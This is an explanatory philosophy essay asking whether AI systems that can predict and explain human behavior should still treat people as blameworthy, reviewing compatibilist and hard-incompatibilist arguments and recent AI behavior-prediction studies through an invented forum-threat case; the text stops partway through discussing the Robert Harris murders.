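# Should AI systems that can explain human behavior still blame people?

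## The question, the terms and one example

Blame is a negative response to a person for a wrong they did. It can be a private judgment, an emotion such as resentment, or an open rebuke. A person is blameworthy if blame would fit what they did, whether or not anyone blames them.

AI systems now take part in decisions that depend on whether someone is to blame. A system that moderates a forum chooses between a warning and a ban. One that assists a court may have to summarize how far an offender was at fault. People who have fallen out with a colleague describe the quarrel to a chatbot and ask who was in the wrong. The system may also be able to explain why the person acted badly by pointing to their childhood, the week they had or the behavior of those around them. Should it still treat the person as blameworthy?

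Nearly everyone agrees that some explanations remove blame. A driver who hits a cyclist during a first, unforeseeable seizure has done nothing to deserve it. But presumably every act has causes of some kind, and if having causes were enough, nobody would ever be blameworthy. It would also follow that a system should excuse more people as it got better at explaining them, although nothing about those people had changed. So either something separates the explanations that remove blame from the ones that don't, or blame was a mistake all along. Philosophers defend both answers. (Who answers for harm that a machine does is a different question.)

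### Cause, responsibility and blame

The word "responsible" has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* separates causal responsibility from moral responsibility. A person is causally responsible for a harm simply if they brought it about, which even a very young child can do. To be morally responsible, the person must also have certain powers and capacities, roughly those of a normal adult, and the act must come from their use of them.

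A person can be morally responsible for something without deserving blame. A nurse who smashes a pharmacy window to reach adrenaline for a dying customer is morally responsible for the broken window, but nobody should blame her for it. The encyclopedia gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion and are capable of being responsible for things, but their ignorance counts against blaming them. A causal explanation of a harm is therefore relevant to blame only when it reveals something about the person's capacities, knowledge or circumstances.

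### Replies to an accusation

In *Justification, Excuse, and Mitigation in Criminal Law*, the legal philosopher John Gardner sorts the possible replies to the question "Why did you hit him?" Someone who answers "He was trying to strangle me" offers a justification, claiming that hitting him was the right thing to do in the circumstances. Someone who lost their temper after an afternoon of goading offers an excuse, claiming that the blow was wrong but an understandable human reaction. Someone whose new medicine left them with no idea what they were doing makes a more drastic claim, that they were not responsible for their actions at all. Gardner calls this a denial of responsibility, but philosophers usually call it an exemption. The standard cases are early childhood and severe mental illness.

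Some legal writers treat exemptions as a kind of excuse. Gardner objects that this hides something people care about. A woman who has killed an abusive husband might plead self-defense, provocation, or mental illness caused by the abuse. The first two pleas present her as someone who reacted reasonably. The plea of illness gives up that claim, so she may prefer to plead provocation to protect her self-respect, even where illness would be the easier way to an acquittal. An AI system that explains a wrongdoer's actions by their trauma in effect pleads illness for them, whether or not they want that.

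Mitigation reduces blame or punishment but falls short of an excuse. If the goading was too slight to count as a defense, it may still shorten the sentence. Criminal courts need a sharp line between a defense and a mitigating factor because they either convict a person of a given crime or they don't. Gardner points out that outside the law, guilt comes in degrees and this line disappears. A moderator's decision is closer to everyday blame than to a criminal verdict, because the moderator can choose anything from a warning to a permanent ban.

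### Determinism and free will

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, including choices. Compatibilism is the view that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true. Compatibilists have traditionally defended this view by distinguishing causing from forcing. A man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint is forced to act, but a man who buys a hat on a whim is not, even if earlier events made the whim inevitable.

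Libertarians about free will (a view unrelated to political libertarianism) think that free will is incompatible with determinism and that people have free will, so at least some choices are not determined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes hard incompatibilism, the view that no one has the free will that basic desert requires, whether or not determinism is true. Basic desert means deserving blame just because one knowingly did wrong, apart from any good the blame would do. On this view, chance doesn't give people the free will they would need, because they have no more control over random events in their brains than over the distant past.

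*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports a 2020 survey of academic philosophers on these and other questions. Of the 7,685 invited, 23% completed it. PhilPapers' results page for this question, *Free will*, records answers from 1,758 people. Of these, 59.2% accepted or leaned toward compatibilism, 18.8% libertarianism and 11.2% "no free will". Most of the rest were undecided, held some other view or objected to the question. In a narrower group of departments that can be compared over time, support for compatibilism rose from 59.1% in 2009 to 62.8% in 2020.

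The answer "no free will" is broader than hard incompatibilism, since it also includes people who reject free will because they believe determinism is true. The question was also about free will rather than blame, so a compatibilist could choose the majority answer and still think that much of the blame people hand out is undeserved. Still, a system that treated every causal explanation as a reason to withdraw blame would agree with a fairly small minority of philosophers.

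### How well AI systems predict people

The best-known attempt to predict human choices in general is Centaur, a model that Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model (an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and responds in words). They trained it further on records of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices, and held back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur predicted those participants' choices better than psychologists' specialized models in all but one experiment, though the margin was modest. Its average score is equivalent to assigning a probability of roughly 64% to the choice a person actually made, compared with 57% for the specialized models. Centaur also did well on kinds of experiment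 absent from its training data, including one on moral decisions.

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to simulate particular people. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, and the participants also filled in surveys and played economic games for real money. The researchers then gave a language model one person's interview and survey answers and told it to respond as that person. In the current version of the study, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the simulations matched 72.8% of people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes. Always picking the most common answer would match 59.3%. The participants themselves gave the same answer only 79.5% of the time when they retook the survey two weeks later, so the simulations were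 fairly close to the highest accuracy one could expect.

But the interviews did not help at all with the games, the part of the study closest to actual conduct. None of the simulations did better than guessing that everyone would play like the average participant.

Chiron, a model that Ye, Huo and colleagues describe in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026), is probably the strongest result of 2026. They trained it on questionnaires, personal writing and published results of social science experiments. Across 29 domains, it predicted individuals' answers and choices with a mean accuracy of 0.504, a clear gain over the low scores of leading general-purpose models, which ranged from 0.393 to 0.418.

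Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) argue in *Item-Mean Surrogates* that accuracy scores overstate how much such models capture about individuals. If most people answer a question in much the same way, a model can score well by predicting the average answer for everyone. So they subtracted the average in four public datasets, leaving only how each person differs from the rest. The models' predictions accounted for between 1.8% and 10.8% of that variation, and predicting the average answer beat the models in all four datasets. Human inconsistency explains only part of this shortfall, because 61% of the variation was stable in the dataset where people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a study of personality questionnaires, also warns that a low average error is not in itself evidence that a model can predict individuals.

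Part of the trouble may come from post-training, the stage in which companies turn raw language models into assistants. According to *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), this stage makes the models' behavior less like people's, across model families and sizes.

The optimistic and the pessimistic results conflict less than they seem to. Park and colleagues used a newer model and long interviews, and did much better than guessing the most common answer. Ahn and colleagues found that models captured individual differences far better on questions about which policies a person supports than on other questions. Political and social attitudes tend to go together, so a few of someone's opinions are a good guide to the others, but it is harder to predict what that person will do on a particular night.

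### Why prediction is not yet a causal model

A causal model is a set of variables and equations that can be used to work out what would happen if someone changed one of the variables. A model can predict well without containing a causal model. For example, if forum users who post at four in the morning are much more likely to post threats, the hour is a useful predictor of threats. But if sleeplessness causes both the late posts and the threats, closing the forum at night will not make anyone calmer.

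Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, showed that a model can predict behavior well on the wrong basis. They took four tasks on which Centaur did especially well and deleted the instructions to participants. In another version they replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time. A model that worked through the task as a person does should have dropped to about chance without instructions, and should have answered "J" when told to. In both versions Centaur still predicted the human choices better than the specialized models on all four tasks. With everything removed except the sequence of past choices, it still did so on two of the four. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on statistical cues in the data, which might include people's habit of repeating or alternating their answers. Its predictions did get worse each time, so it had been making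 some use of the removed text. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects more generally that Centaur models behavior but proposes no mechanisms of cognition.

The same caution applies when a system gives reasons for its forecast. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) presents a method for showing which of a person's survey answers affect a prediction, and in which direction. The interpretation covers the simulator's inputs and outputs, and explicitly not a causal process in the respondent's mind. An explanation of why a system predicted an act can therefore be accurate and still be wrong about why the person did it.

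The gap is narrower for groups. Experiments show how changing a condition affects people's behavior, and Ye and colleagues tested Chiron on 15 that were kept out of its training. It correctly predicted the direction of the effects about 90% of the time. General-purpose models have more trouble with the size of effects. The best simulations by Park and colleagues overstated the effects in five experiments, including one about intent and blame, by a median factor of almost five. Even a correct average effect doesn't show what would have made a difference to a particular person. Blame often depends on that, for instance on whether the person could recognize a reason to stop and act on it, a capacity philosophers call reasons-responsiveness.

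### The case of Daniel

In an invented example, Daniel, who is 24 and has lost his job, posts threats against his former manager on an internet forum. An AI system had predicted a 90% chance that he would do this, based on abuse in his childhood, the sleep he had lost since his dismissal, and a pile-on by other forum users. Daniel knew the rule against threats, and had stopped himself before when he felt like posting them.

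None of the results above would support such a confident forecast of one person's single act. The example assumes one anyway, because if an explanation this strong doesn't remove blame, a weaker one of the same sort won't either. A 90% forecast still doesn't show that the past fixed what Daniel did. If it is well calibrated, about ten in every hundred people in his position don't post the threats. A better forecast wouldn't settle the question either, because a deterministic process can be very hard to predict, as the weather often is, and some processes that involve real chance are easy to predict because one outcome is far more likely than the others.

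Nothing in Daniel's history justifies the threats. The abuse might support an exemption if it had badly damaged his ability to control himself. His lost sleep looks more like mitigation, and the pile-on partly resembles provocation, although the man he threatened was not one of the people provoking him. He had stopped himself before, which counts toward blaming him because it suggests that he was able to control himself.

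The system faces different decisions in different roles. As the forum's moderator, it can delete the posts, warn Daniel or ban him. If it assists a court that tries him, its account of him may affect the verdict or the sentence. Daniel might also ask it for advice the next morning, ashamed or still furious. The manager, who has read the threats, might ask it what to think of Daniel.

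## The case that no one deserves blame

Hard incompatibilists think that nobody deserves blame, including people with happy childhoods and people whose conduct no one can explain. Someone who reads the forecast about Daniel might also conclude that he can't really deserve blame, because a person with his childhood could hardly have acted otherwise after such a week. But the hard incompatibilists' conclusion doesn't depend on his history being unusually bad.

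The philosophers Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso, two leading defenders of this view, argue by elimination. People don't deserve blame for choices determined by factors beyond their control, and they still don't if chance plays a part. They might deserve it if they had a special power to start new chains of causes, but physics gives us strong reasons to doubt that anyone does.

### What basic desert means

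In *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered*, Caruso and Pereboom describe basic desert as the idea that wrongdoers deserve blame, and the pain or harm of punishment, solely because they acted wrongly. The idea is also supposed to apply to people who didn't know they were acting wrongly but should have.

Desert is non-basic if it depends on something further, such as the good effects of blaming. A school might have a rule that students who cheat deserve detention, and keep the rule only because it discourages cheating. Caruso and Pereboom attribute this kind of view to the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Manuel Vargas, who defend the practice of giving people what they deserve because it has good consequences. A hard incompatibilist can accept that blame often does good, and can still say that Daniel caused fear or ask him why he did it.

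In *Origination, Moral Responsibility, and Life-Hopes*, Caruso (2018) suggests isolating basic desert by imagining an all-knowing judge who decides how to treat people after they have died, when rewards and punishments can no longer deter, reform or protect anyone. If the judge would have any reason to treat a murderer even slightly worse than other people, that reason must be basic desert. Hard incompatibilists think the judge would have no such reason.

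### Pereboom's four cases

A familiar argument against blame is that if determinism is true, nobody could have done otherwise. Pereboom doesn't rely on it, because he thinks having no real alternative doesn't rule out blame. Caruso explains why with an example in *Précis of Derk Pereboom’s Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, a summary of Pereboom's 2014 book. Joe claims a tax deduction he knows is illegal. Unknown to him, a neuroscientist has put a device in his brain that would make him cheat if he began to pay serious attention to moral reasons. He never does, so the device stays idle and he cheats on his own. Joe seems to be at fault, even though the device would have stopped him from choosing honestly. Pereboom therefore thinks blame depends on where a decision comes from.

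His four cases are about a Professor Plum, who decides to kill a woman called White for his own advantage. Pereboom gives Plum every capacity that the leading compatibilists ask for. The decision is in character, since Plum is often selfish, and no irresistible desire drives him. He wants to kill White and is content to have that desire. He responds to reasons, because he would have held back if he had expected much worse consequences for himself. He also understands moral reasons and usually acts on them when his selfish reasons are weak. The cases differ in how he came to make the decision:

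1. Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain by a radio-like technology. Just before he starts to think about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, knowing that he will then decide to kill her. He would not have done so otherwise.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life to reason egoistically much of the time, and in his present situation this determines his decision. (Mr Puppet, an invented criminal whom Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen use in a similar argument, is a close relative.)
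3. Plum's community trained him to be egoistic before he was old enough to resist or change the training, and this now determines his decision.
4. Plum had a normal upbringing in a universe where the past and the laws of nature determine everything, including his decision.

At the moment of decision, exactly the same things happen in Plum's brain in all four cases.

Pereboom expects most readers to agree that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. His key premise is that no difference between neighboring cases could explain why Plum would be responsible in one but not the other. In Case 2, the interference happens decades before the murder instead of seconds, but it is hard to see why a longer delay would make Plum more blameworthy. In Case 3, Plum's community trains him instead of scientists programming him, but he has no more say in the training than he had in the programming. Case 4 differs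 because nobody sets out to shape him. To test whether that matters, Pereboom replaces the scientists with a machine that came into existence by accident, and Plum still seems blameless. Pereboom concludes that the best explanation for Plum's blamelessness is that factors beyond his control determined his decision, which is true of everyone's decisions in a deterministic universe.

### Replies to the four cases

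Critics can take a soft line and say that Plum is responsible in some of the four cases, but that in the others manipulation takes away something he needs to be responsible. Or they can take a hard line and say that he may be responsible in all four.

John Martin Fischer, a prominent compatibilist, takes the soft line. In *Review of Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life, by Derk Pereboom*, he calls Pereboom's view very plausible and even deeply attractive, but he has not adopted it. *Reactivity in Charge*, an essay critical of Fischer, reports that he still defends basic desert, though he shares some of the skeptics' concerns about criminal justice. Fischer thinks people are responsible only if they own the reasoning that leads them to act, which roughly means that they have come to accept it as theirs. He thinks the man in Case 2, whom scientists programmed in infancy, can do that over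 the years, but the man in Case 1, whose brain they altered a moment ago, can't.

In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom points out that momentary outside influences are common. People behave worse after their team loses and judge others more harshly when the room smells bad, yet we don't say that their reasoning has stopped being their own. Fischer also worries that readers picture the button as producing an irresistible urge, so Pereboom adds some numbers. The scientists work out that Plum needs at least 15 units of egoism to decide on murder in these exact circumstances, and they give him 15. If he had just heard about a pay rise, he would have needed 16 and would not have killed White.

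Another objection, from the philosopher Eddy Nahmias, is that readers may assume the scientists would have pushed harder if Plum had been kinder, whereas ordinary causes don't adjust to get a particular result. Pereboom replies by stipulating that the scientists' equipment can't produce more than 15 units.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general weakness of soft-line replies. If a critic names a capacity that the manipulated man lacks, the defender can rewrite the story so that the man has it. So the critic needs a condition that people in a deterministic world can meet but manipulated people can't, even in principle.

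But these repairs also weaken Pereboom's argument. Each makes Plum more like an ordinary man in a bad mood, and the more ordinary he is, the less obvious it is that he is blameless. Pereboom twice allows for readers whose intuition changes at this point. He reminds them that the scientists correctly calculated that 15 units would guarantee the murder. This will hardly persuade a compatibilist, since compatibilists already think people can be responsible for decisions that earlier events guaranteed.

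Michael McKenna, who takes the hard line, starts with the ordinary case. He argues that it isn't clear that an ordinary man in a deterministic universe lacks responsibility, so if nothing relevant separates the cases, it isn't clear that Plum lacks it in Case 1 either. Pereboom objects to this starting point. People assume in daily life that wrongdoers are responsible, without thinking about any theory of what causes human action. Once they do consider such theories, he says, they should treat responsibility as an open question and look for examples that might help settle it. Case 1 could be such an example, and McKenna's doubt would carry over to it unchanged only if the question were already closed.

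Many people find the hard line difficult to believe because it implies that scientists could make a man deserve to suffer by pressing a button. Still, Pereboom concedes that his argument is "not rationally coercive," meaning that a compatibilist can have different intuitions about the cases without being irrational. The four cases are better seen as a choice for compatibilists, who must either accept that a manipulated man can deserve blame or find a difference between him and an ordinary person that no new version of the story can remove.

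### Why chance does not help

If determinism is false, some choices may be undetermined, and libertarians hope to find free will in those choices. Pereboom asks them to consider someone whose moral and selfish motives are evenly balanced. Everything that has happened so far, including everything in the person's mind, gives each decision a 50% chance. Nothing else settles which one occurs, so the person doesn't settle it. Pereboom calls this the disappearing agent objection.

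The philosopher Peter van Inwagen makes a similar point by imagining that God rewinds history to just before an undetermined choice and lets it run again. The person is exactly the same up to the moment of choice, but the second run may end differently. In Daniel's case, the 10% chance that he would not post the threats might be real chance rather than a gap in the system's knowledge. If so, he would not post them in some replays. Nothing about him would explain why he posted them in this one, so his doing so looks like bad luck rather than a ground for blame.

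Some libertarians reply that the person, rather than events in the person's mind, directly causes the decision. Pereboom accepts that this power, which philosophers call agent causation, would give people the control they need. *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* explains his objection, which comes from physics. If the laws of nature are deterministic, free decisions could fit them only by an incredible coincidence. Probabilistic laws don't remove the problem. Take all the possible actions whose physical side has a probability of 0.32. The laws imply that, over a large number of occasions, very close to 32% of them will happen. If free agents settle each one, their choices would keep matching that figure only by a remarkable accident. Agent causation remains conceivable, but Pereboom thinks we have no good reason to believe in it.

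Another group of libertarians holds that free decisions have no cause at all. Pereboom can't see how anyone would control a decision like that.

### The regress and the argument from luck

Galen Strawson argues, without appealing to determinism or chance, that true responsibility is impossible. (His father, P. F. Strawson, wrote one of the best-known defenses of blame.) When people act for a reason, what they do depends on their values, preferences and ideals. To be truly responsible for the act, they must also be responsible for having those values, which means having chosen them consciously and for reasons. But nobody can choose for reasons without already having some values to choose by, and they would need to have chosen those as well. The choices would have to go back forever, which is impossible. Daniel could have spent years working on his temper, but whether he wanted to, and whether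 it worked, would have depended on the character he already had.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several objections to Strawson's regress argument. Alfred Mele holds that an action can be up to someone who did not choose their character. A woman who never chose to care about money may still be able to choose whether to steal it. Strawson's defenders reply that it is very hard to believe someone can be responsible for an act if none of the factors behind it were up to them. This disagreement resembles the one about Plum, and the regress argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who was not persuaded by the four cases.

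Critics also object that Strawson sets the standard too high. He defines true responsibility as the kind that could make it just to send some people to eternal torment in hell. Someone could agree that nobody is responsible in that sense and still think Daniel deserves a rebuke. Caruso's imaginary judge is a more useful test here because it concerns whether a wrongdoer deserves any worse treatment, however slight.

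Neil Levy argues that every morally significant act is subject to one or both of two kinds of luck, and that each kind undermines responsibility. *Constitutive luck* is luck in a person's traits and dispositions. *Present luck* is luck in the circumstances around an action, such as the person's mood, a distraction, or which considerations happen to come to mind. A compatibilist might object that adults gradually make their traits their own by working on them. Levy replies that "we cannot undo the effects of luck with more luck", because this effort comes from the traits they started with or from the luck of the moment.

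This argument fits Daniel very well. The abuse was bad constitutive luck, and the pile-on was at least partly bad present luck. It is less clear that the argument covers everyone. Levy counts something outside a person's direct control as luck only if it matters to them and either could easily have gone differently or varies enough between people. By this definition, someone with an ordinary temper and upbringing may not have been lucky or unlucky to have them. The four cases, if they work, apply to everyone.

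### The argument from burden of proof

None of these arguments is conclusive, but some skeptics think they don't need to be. In *Free Will and the Asymmetrical Justifiability of Holding Morally Responsible*, Vilhauer (2015) describes a man called Skip. Malicious neuroscientists have forcibly implanted a device in his brain. The device may, at random, take over his practical reasoning completely, and if it does, neither Skip nor anyone else can tell. Skip commits a murder. Other scientists then remove the device and establish that it operated at most once.

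If the device operated, Skip didn't act freely. Vilhauer thinks that even if we learned there was a 90%, 95% or 99% chance that the device stayed idle, it would be wrong to make Skip suffer in retribution, though it might be sensible to detain him for observation. He concludes that seriously harmful blame is justified only if no one can reasonably doubt that the person acted freely. Criminal courts set a similar standard for guilt.

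The next step is to show that such doubt is reasonable for everyone. Most philosophers think that debating free will can bring them closer to the truth. That makes sense only if some of their opponents' objections are reasonable, and a reasonable objection gives grounds for reasonable doubt. Compatibilists can accept this without giving up their view. We also wouldn't expect philosophers to split as they did in the 2020 survey if the matter were beyond reasonable doubt, although the share who hold a view isn't the probability that it's true.

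*Taking Free Will Skepticism Seriously* (Vilhauer, 2012) argues that doubt about free will differs from doubt about whether other minds exist, which philosophers also debate but nobody thinks we should act on. Morality makes little sense without other people, but people who doubt free will can keep their basic moral reasons because morality can survive without desert.

In *Justice without Retribution*, Caruso (2020) argues against retributivism, the view that punishment is justified because wrongdoers deserve it. He argues that because punishment does severe harm, the state must meet a high standard of proof for its justification. Retributivists appeal to basic desert, which he says no one has established to that standard. Caruso notes that skeptics and compatibilists agree that people have capacities such as reasons-responsiveness. They disagree about whether these capacities are enough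 for desert, and a more detailed study of an offender's mind wouldn't settle that.

The legal scholar Stephen Morse puts the burden of proof on those who deny responsibility. He argues that responsibility is part of common sense and fits a reasonable philosophical theory, so he will keep believing in it until someone produces an indisputable argument against it. Caruso answers that common sense may deserve the benefit of the doubt when little depends on it, as with belief in the external world, but not when the state relies on it to lock people up.

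However, "beyond a reasonable doubt" is a rule about evidence at trials and may not apply to philosophy. *What Unconditional Credence in Individual Desert Claims Does Retributivism Require?* points out that jurors must be sure that the defendant pulled the trigger and meant to kill, but no one asks them whether people have free will. The rule shows at most that, if people can deserve punishment, we must be sure that a particular person does. Walen (2015) went further in *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt* and said that nobody had yet given a good reason for the rule even in criminal trials.

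The essay on credence also distinguishes between knowingly harming people who don't deserve it and imposing a risk of undeserved harm. It allows punishment at only 50% confidence that offenders deserve it, if the risk to them is worth taking to protect future victims. But whereas mistaken verdicts harm a few people, doubt about free will is doubt about whether any offenders deserve punishment. Either many do or none do, so at 50% confidence there would be an even chance that the state was wronging everyone it punished on grounds of desert.

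The need to protect future victims is a serious reason to stop dangerous people, but not to make them suffer. Caruso would detain them for reasons like those that justify quarantine. Shaw (2024), in *Expanding The Scope of The Epistemic Argument to Cover Nonpunitive Incapacitation*, argues that this kind of detention should face the same burden of proof as punishment.

We could also make the mistake of withholding blame that someone does deserve. If Daniel deserves it, his former manager may feel that anyone who refuses to blame him is taking his side. Vilhauer answers that we need stronger reasons to harm people than to refrain from harming them. Courts already accept that some guilty people will go free, but they still convict many others. A society that accepted Vilhauer's argument would never punish anyone on the grounds that they deserved it, so if that were a mistake, the society would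 make it in every case.

Even so, the manager's loss would be limited. Other people could still tell him that the threats were unacceptable and that he didn't bring them on himself, and they could make sure the threats stopped. He would miss out only on seeing Daniel suffer because Daniel deserved it, and his claim to that is as doubtful as basic desert itself. Mild blame is different because it does Daniel little harm, while refusing to blame him at all could hurt the manager a good deal. Vilhauer limits his argument to serious blame, such as brutal imprisonment or shaming that leaves a permanent stigma, and says that most blame is nothing like this. Caruso allows that a lower burden may be enough for personal resentment. The argument is therefore strong against a prison sentence that rests on desert alone, but weak against a brief rebuke.

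### What the view implies about Daniel

On the hard incompatibilist view, Daniel doesn't deserve blame, and he wouldn't deserve it even if the system knew nothing about him. The forecast adds no premise to the argument, but a detailed causal model can make the existing premises vivid, because a reader who follows Daniel's life from the abuse to the threats will find it easier to see him as the Plum of Case 3. The same reader may still blame the users who piled on, because nobody has looked into their childhoods. Hard incompatibilists would call that a mistake, since those users' actions also came from factors beyond their control. A system that accepted the view could not treat people more leniently just because it knew more about them. It would have to stop treating anyone as deserving blame or praise.

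It might also have to change how it talks about right and wrong. In his reply to Dana Nelkin, Pereboom accepts that determinism would threaten moral obligation as well as blame. If Daniel could not have been motivated to hold back, it would be unfair, and Pereboom thinks mistaken, to say he ought not to have posted the threats, where "ought" expresses a demand. One could still say it would be better if people didn't make threats, and recommend that Daniel not do it again, in the hope that the advice will help change him.

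Hard incompatibilists think Daniel's having stopped himself on earlier occasions has no bearing on what he deserves, though it seemed to be a reason to blame him. Pereboom thinks Plum is blameless even though he, too, can often control himself.

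## The case that missing capacities excuse and causes do not

Compatibilists give much more weight to the times Daniel stopped himself. They argue that every act has causes, so having causes can't distinguish the driver who has a seizure from a burglar. The legal scholar Stephen Morse uses the term "psycholegal error" for the belief that a cause is in itself an excuse. The driver could not respond to reasons during the seizure, so even a shouted warning would not have changed where the car went. The burglar did respond to reasons when he picked a house without an alarm.

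A hard incompatibilist can agree that this is how people blame and reply that they blame too much. So compatibilists also have to say which capacities matter and why having them should be enough to justify blame.

### Frankfurt's argument about alternatives

People who want to avoid blame often say "I couldn't help it" or "I had no choice." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), it is natural to read these pleas as appeals to the principle that a person is morally responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. The familiar argument that determinism rules out blame relies on this principle.

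Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argues against the principle that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. He imagines that Jones has already decided to do something when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. In one version, Jones carries out his decisions at any cost, so the threat has no effect on him. In a second, he panics, forgets his decision and acts only from fear, and Frankfurt thinks he is not responsible. In a third, Jones would have given in to the threat, but he acts on his earlier decision. Frankfurt thinks he is fully responsible in this case, because the threat played no part in what he did.

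Someone could object that even the third man was able to defy the threat and take the penalty. Frankfurt therefore replaces the threat with a man called Black, who watches Jones make up his mind. If Jones is about to decide against what Black wants, Black will use hypnosis or interfere with his brain to make him decide the other way. Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, and Black never has to act. Jones had no alternative, yet he seems exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black. (Joe, the tax cheat with the idle device in his brain, is a later example of the same kind.)

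Frankfurt concludes that lacking an alternative matters only if it explains what the person did. He proposes that people are not responsible for an act if they did it *only* because they could not have done otherwise. If the principle left out "only", determinism would still threaten responsibility, since the causes that leave a person no alternative also produce the act. Frankfurt's wording lets someone be responsible for an act that was bound to happen, provided they also did it because they really wanted to.

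Alvarez, in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the ‘Principle of Alternate Possibilities’*, argues that these examples make no sense because they require a device that could cause a person to perform an action they can't avoid, which is inconsistent with what it is to act. Other critics say that Jones does have an alternative, since he could at least have started to decide differently. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, calls such alternatives "flickers of freedom" and thinks they are too slight to be the basis of anyone's responsibility.

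Even if Frankfurt is right that people can be responsible without being able to do otherwise, he has answered only one objection to compatibilism. Pereboom agrees with him on this point and still thinks Plum is blameless, because of where Plum's decision came from. Compatibilists also need an account of what makes people responsible.

### Responding to reasons

Fischer begins his account with a man who steers his car to the right. Unknown to him, the steering is faulty, and the car would have gone right even if he had tried to turn left. But he didn't try, and he guided it to the right in the normal way. Fischer says the driver had guidance control of the car but lacked regulative control, the power to make it go elsewhere. In Fischer's view, responsibility requires only guidance control, so it could be compatible with determinism even if regulative control is not.

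*A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini, 2008) sets out and then criticizes the detailed definition of guidance control that Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed. An action is under someone's guidance control if and only if it comes from that person's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. "Mechanism" here means the way the action came about, such as ordinary deliberation or hypnosis. To find out whether a mechanism is responsive, we keep it the same and ask what the person would do in situations where there was sufficient reason to act differently.

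Moderate responsiveness has two parts. Receptivity is the ability to recognize reasons, some of which must be moral. It has to be regular: the person would recognize sufficient reasons in a range of situations that form an understandable pattern. Todd and Tognazzini give the example of someone who buys a concert ticket for $50 and would see that $5 million was too much to pay. If the same buyer would not see that $6 million was too much, the pattern would make no sense, and we should doubt that they were responsible for buying the ticket.

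Reactivity is the ability to turn recognized reasons into choices, and the requirement for it is much weaker. A person meets it if, in at least one possible situation where the same mechanism operates, they recognize a sufficient reason to do otherwise and act on it. The reason doesn't have to be moral. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their 1998 book, Fischer and Ravizza reject a stronger requirement because, if responsible people had to act on every sufficient reason, nobody who knew better and did wrong anyway would be responsible. They defend the weak requirement by claiming that reactivity is "all of a piece", so a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any.

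The last condition is ownership, which Fischer uses to explain why Plum is not responsible in Case 1. Fischer and Ravizza say that people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, which means coming to see themselves as agents whose choices affect the world and as fair targets of praise and blame. Children normally learn to see themselves this way from adults who treat them that way.

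The ownership condition has the odd consequence that people can stop being responsible by becoming convinced that nobody is. Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, discuss Phil, a character invented by Alfred Mele, who reaches this conviction on reflection. They accept that Phil isn't a fair target of blame because he no longer sees himself as one. By the same reasoning, a chatbot could make Daniel blameless for his next threat by persuading him that no one is ever to blame. Fischer has since said that he could drop this part of the account, and the claim that reactivity is all of a piece, without giving up its main conclusions.

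### Wolf's sanity condition

Some people reason competently from terrible values. Wolf (1987), in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, describes JoJo, whose father, a brutal dictator, raises him to share his values. As an adult, JoJo is just as cruel. He does what he wants and approves of his own desires, but Wolf thinks he is not responsible, because his upbringing left him unable to see that his values are wrong. She says he lacks sanity, which she defines as the ability to see the world accurately, including the difference between right and wrong.

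Wolf thinks people need only be sane to be responsible, whether or not they had any control over becoming sane. She offers this condition to replace an impossible one, the demand behind Galen Strawson's regress argument that responsible people must have created themselves.

*Deep Responsibility and “Morality”* (Russell, 2024) explains how Wolf later developed the idea. To deserve blame, a person must have been able to do the right thing for the right reason. They must have had the necessary skills and knowledge, with nothing preventing them from using them. Wolf's example is Rose, a professor who watches television when she ought to be grading papers. Rose is to blame because she knows what she should do and nothing stops her from doing it. Wolf therefore keeps the requirement that Frankfurt rejected, but only for blame. Someone who does the right thing for the right reason deserves praise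 even if they could not have done otherwise.

Wolf also applies her condition to the slaveowners of the 1850s and the Nazis of the 1930s, and concludes that people whose societies strongly encouraged their wrongdoing are less than fully responsible. Many readers will find that hard to accept. She relies on what she takes to be most people's intuition about JoJo, which Faraci and Shoemaker dispute with experimental data in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*. Her argument also risks circularity, because if terrible values were enough to prove that a person can't see what is wrong with those values, the worst people would be the easiest to excuse.

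### The case of Robert Harris

In July 1978 Robert Harris, who was 25, kidnapped two sixteen-year-old boys in California because he wanted their car for a bank robbery. He promised not to hurt them and then shot them both dead. About fifteen minutes later he was eating the hamburgers the boys had bought for lunch and laughing at his brother, who felt too sick to eat.

*La responsabilité et les limites du mal* (2012), the French translation of a 1987 essay by the philosopher Gary Watson, describes Harris's childhood alongside this crime. Harris's mother went into labor months early after his father kicked her. His father beat him, and his mother came to hate him and pushed him away when he tried to touch her. At 14 he went to a federal youth prison, where he was raped several times. One of his sisters remembered that he had cried when Bambi's mother died.

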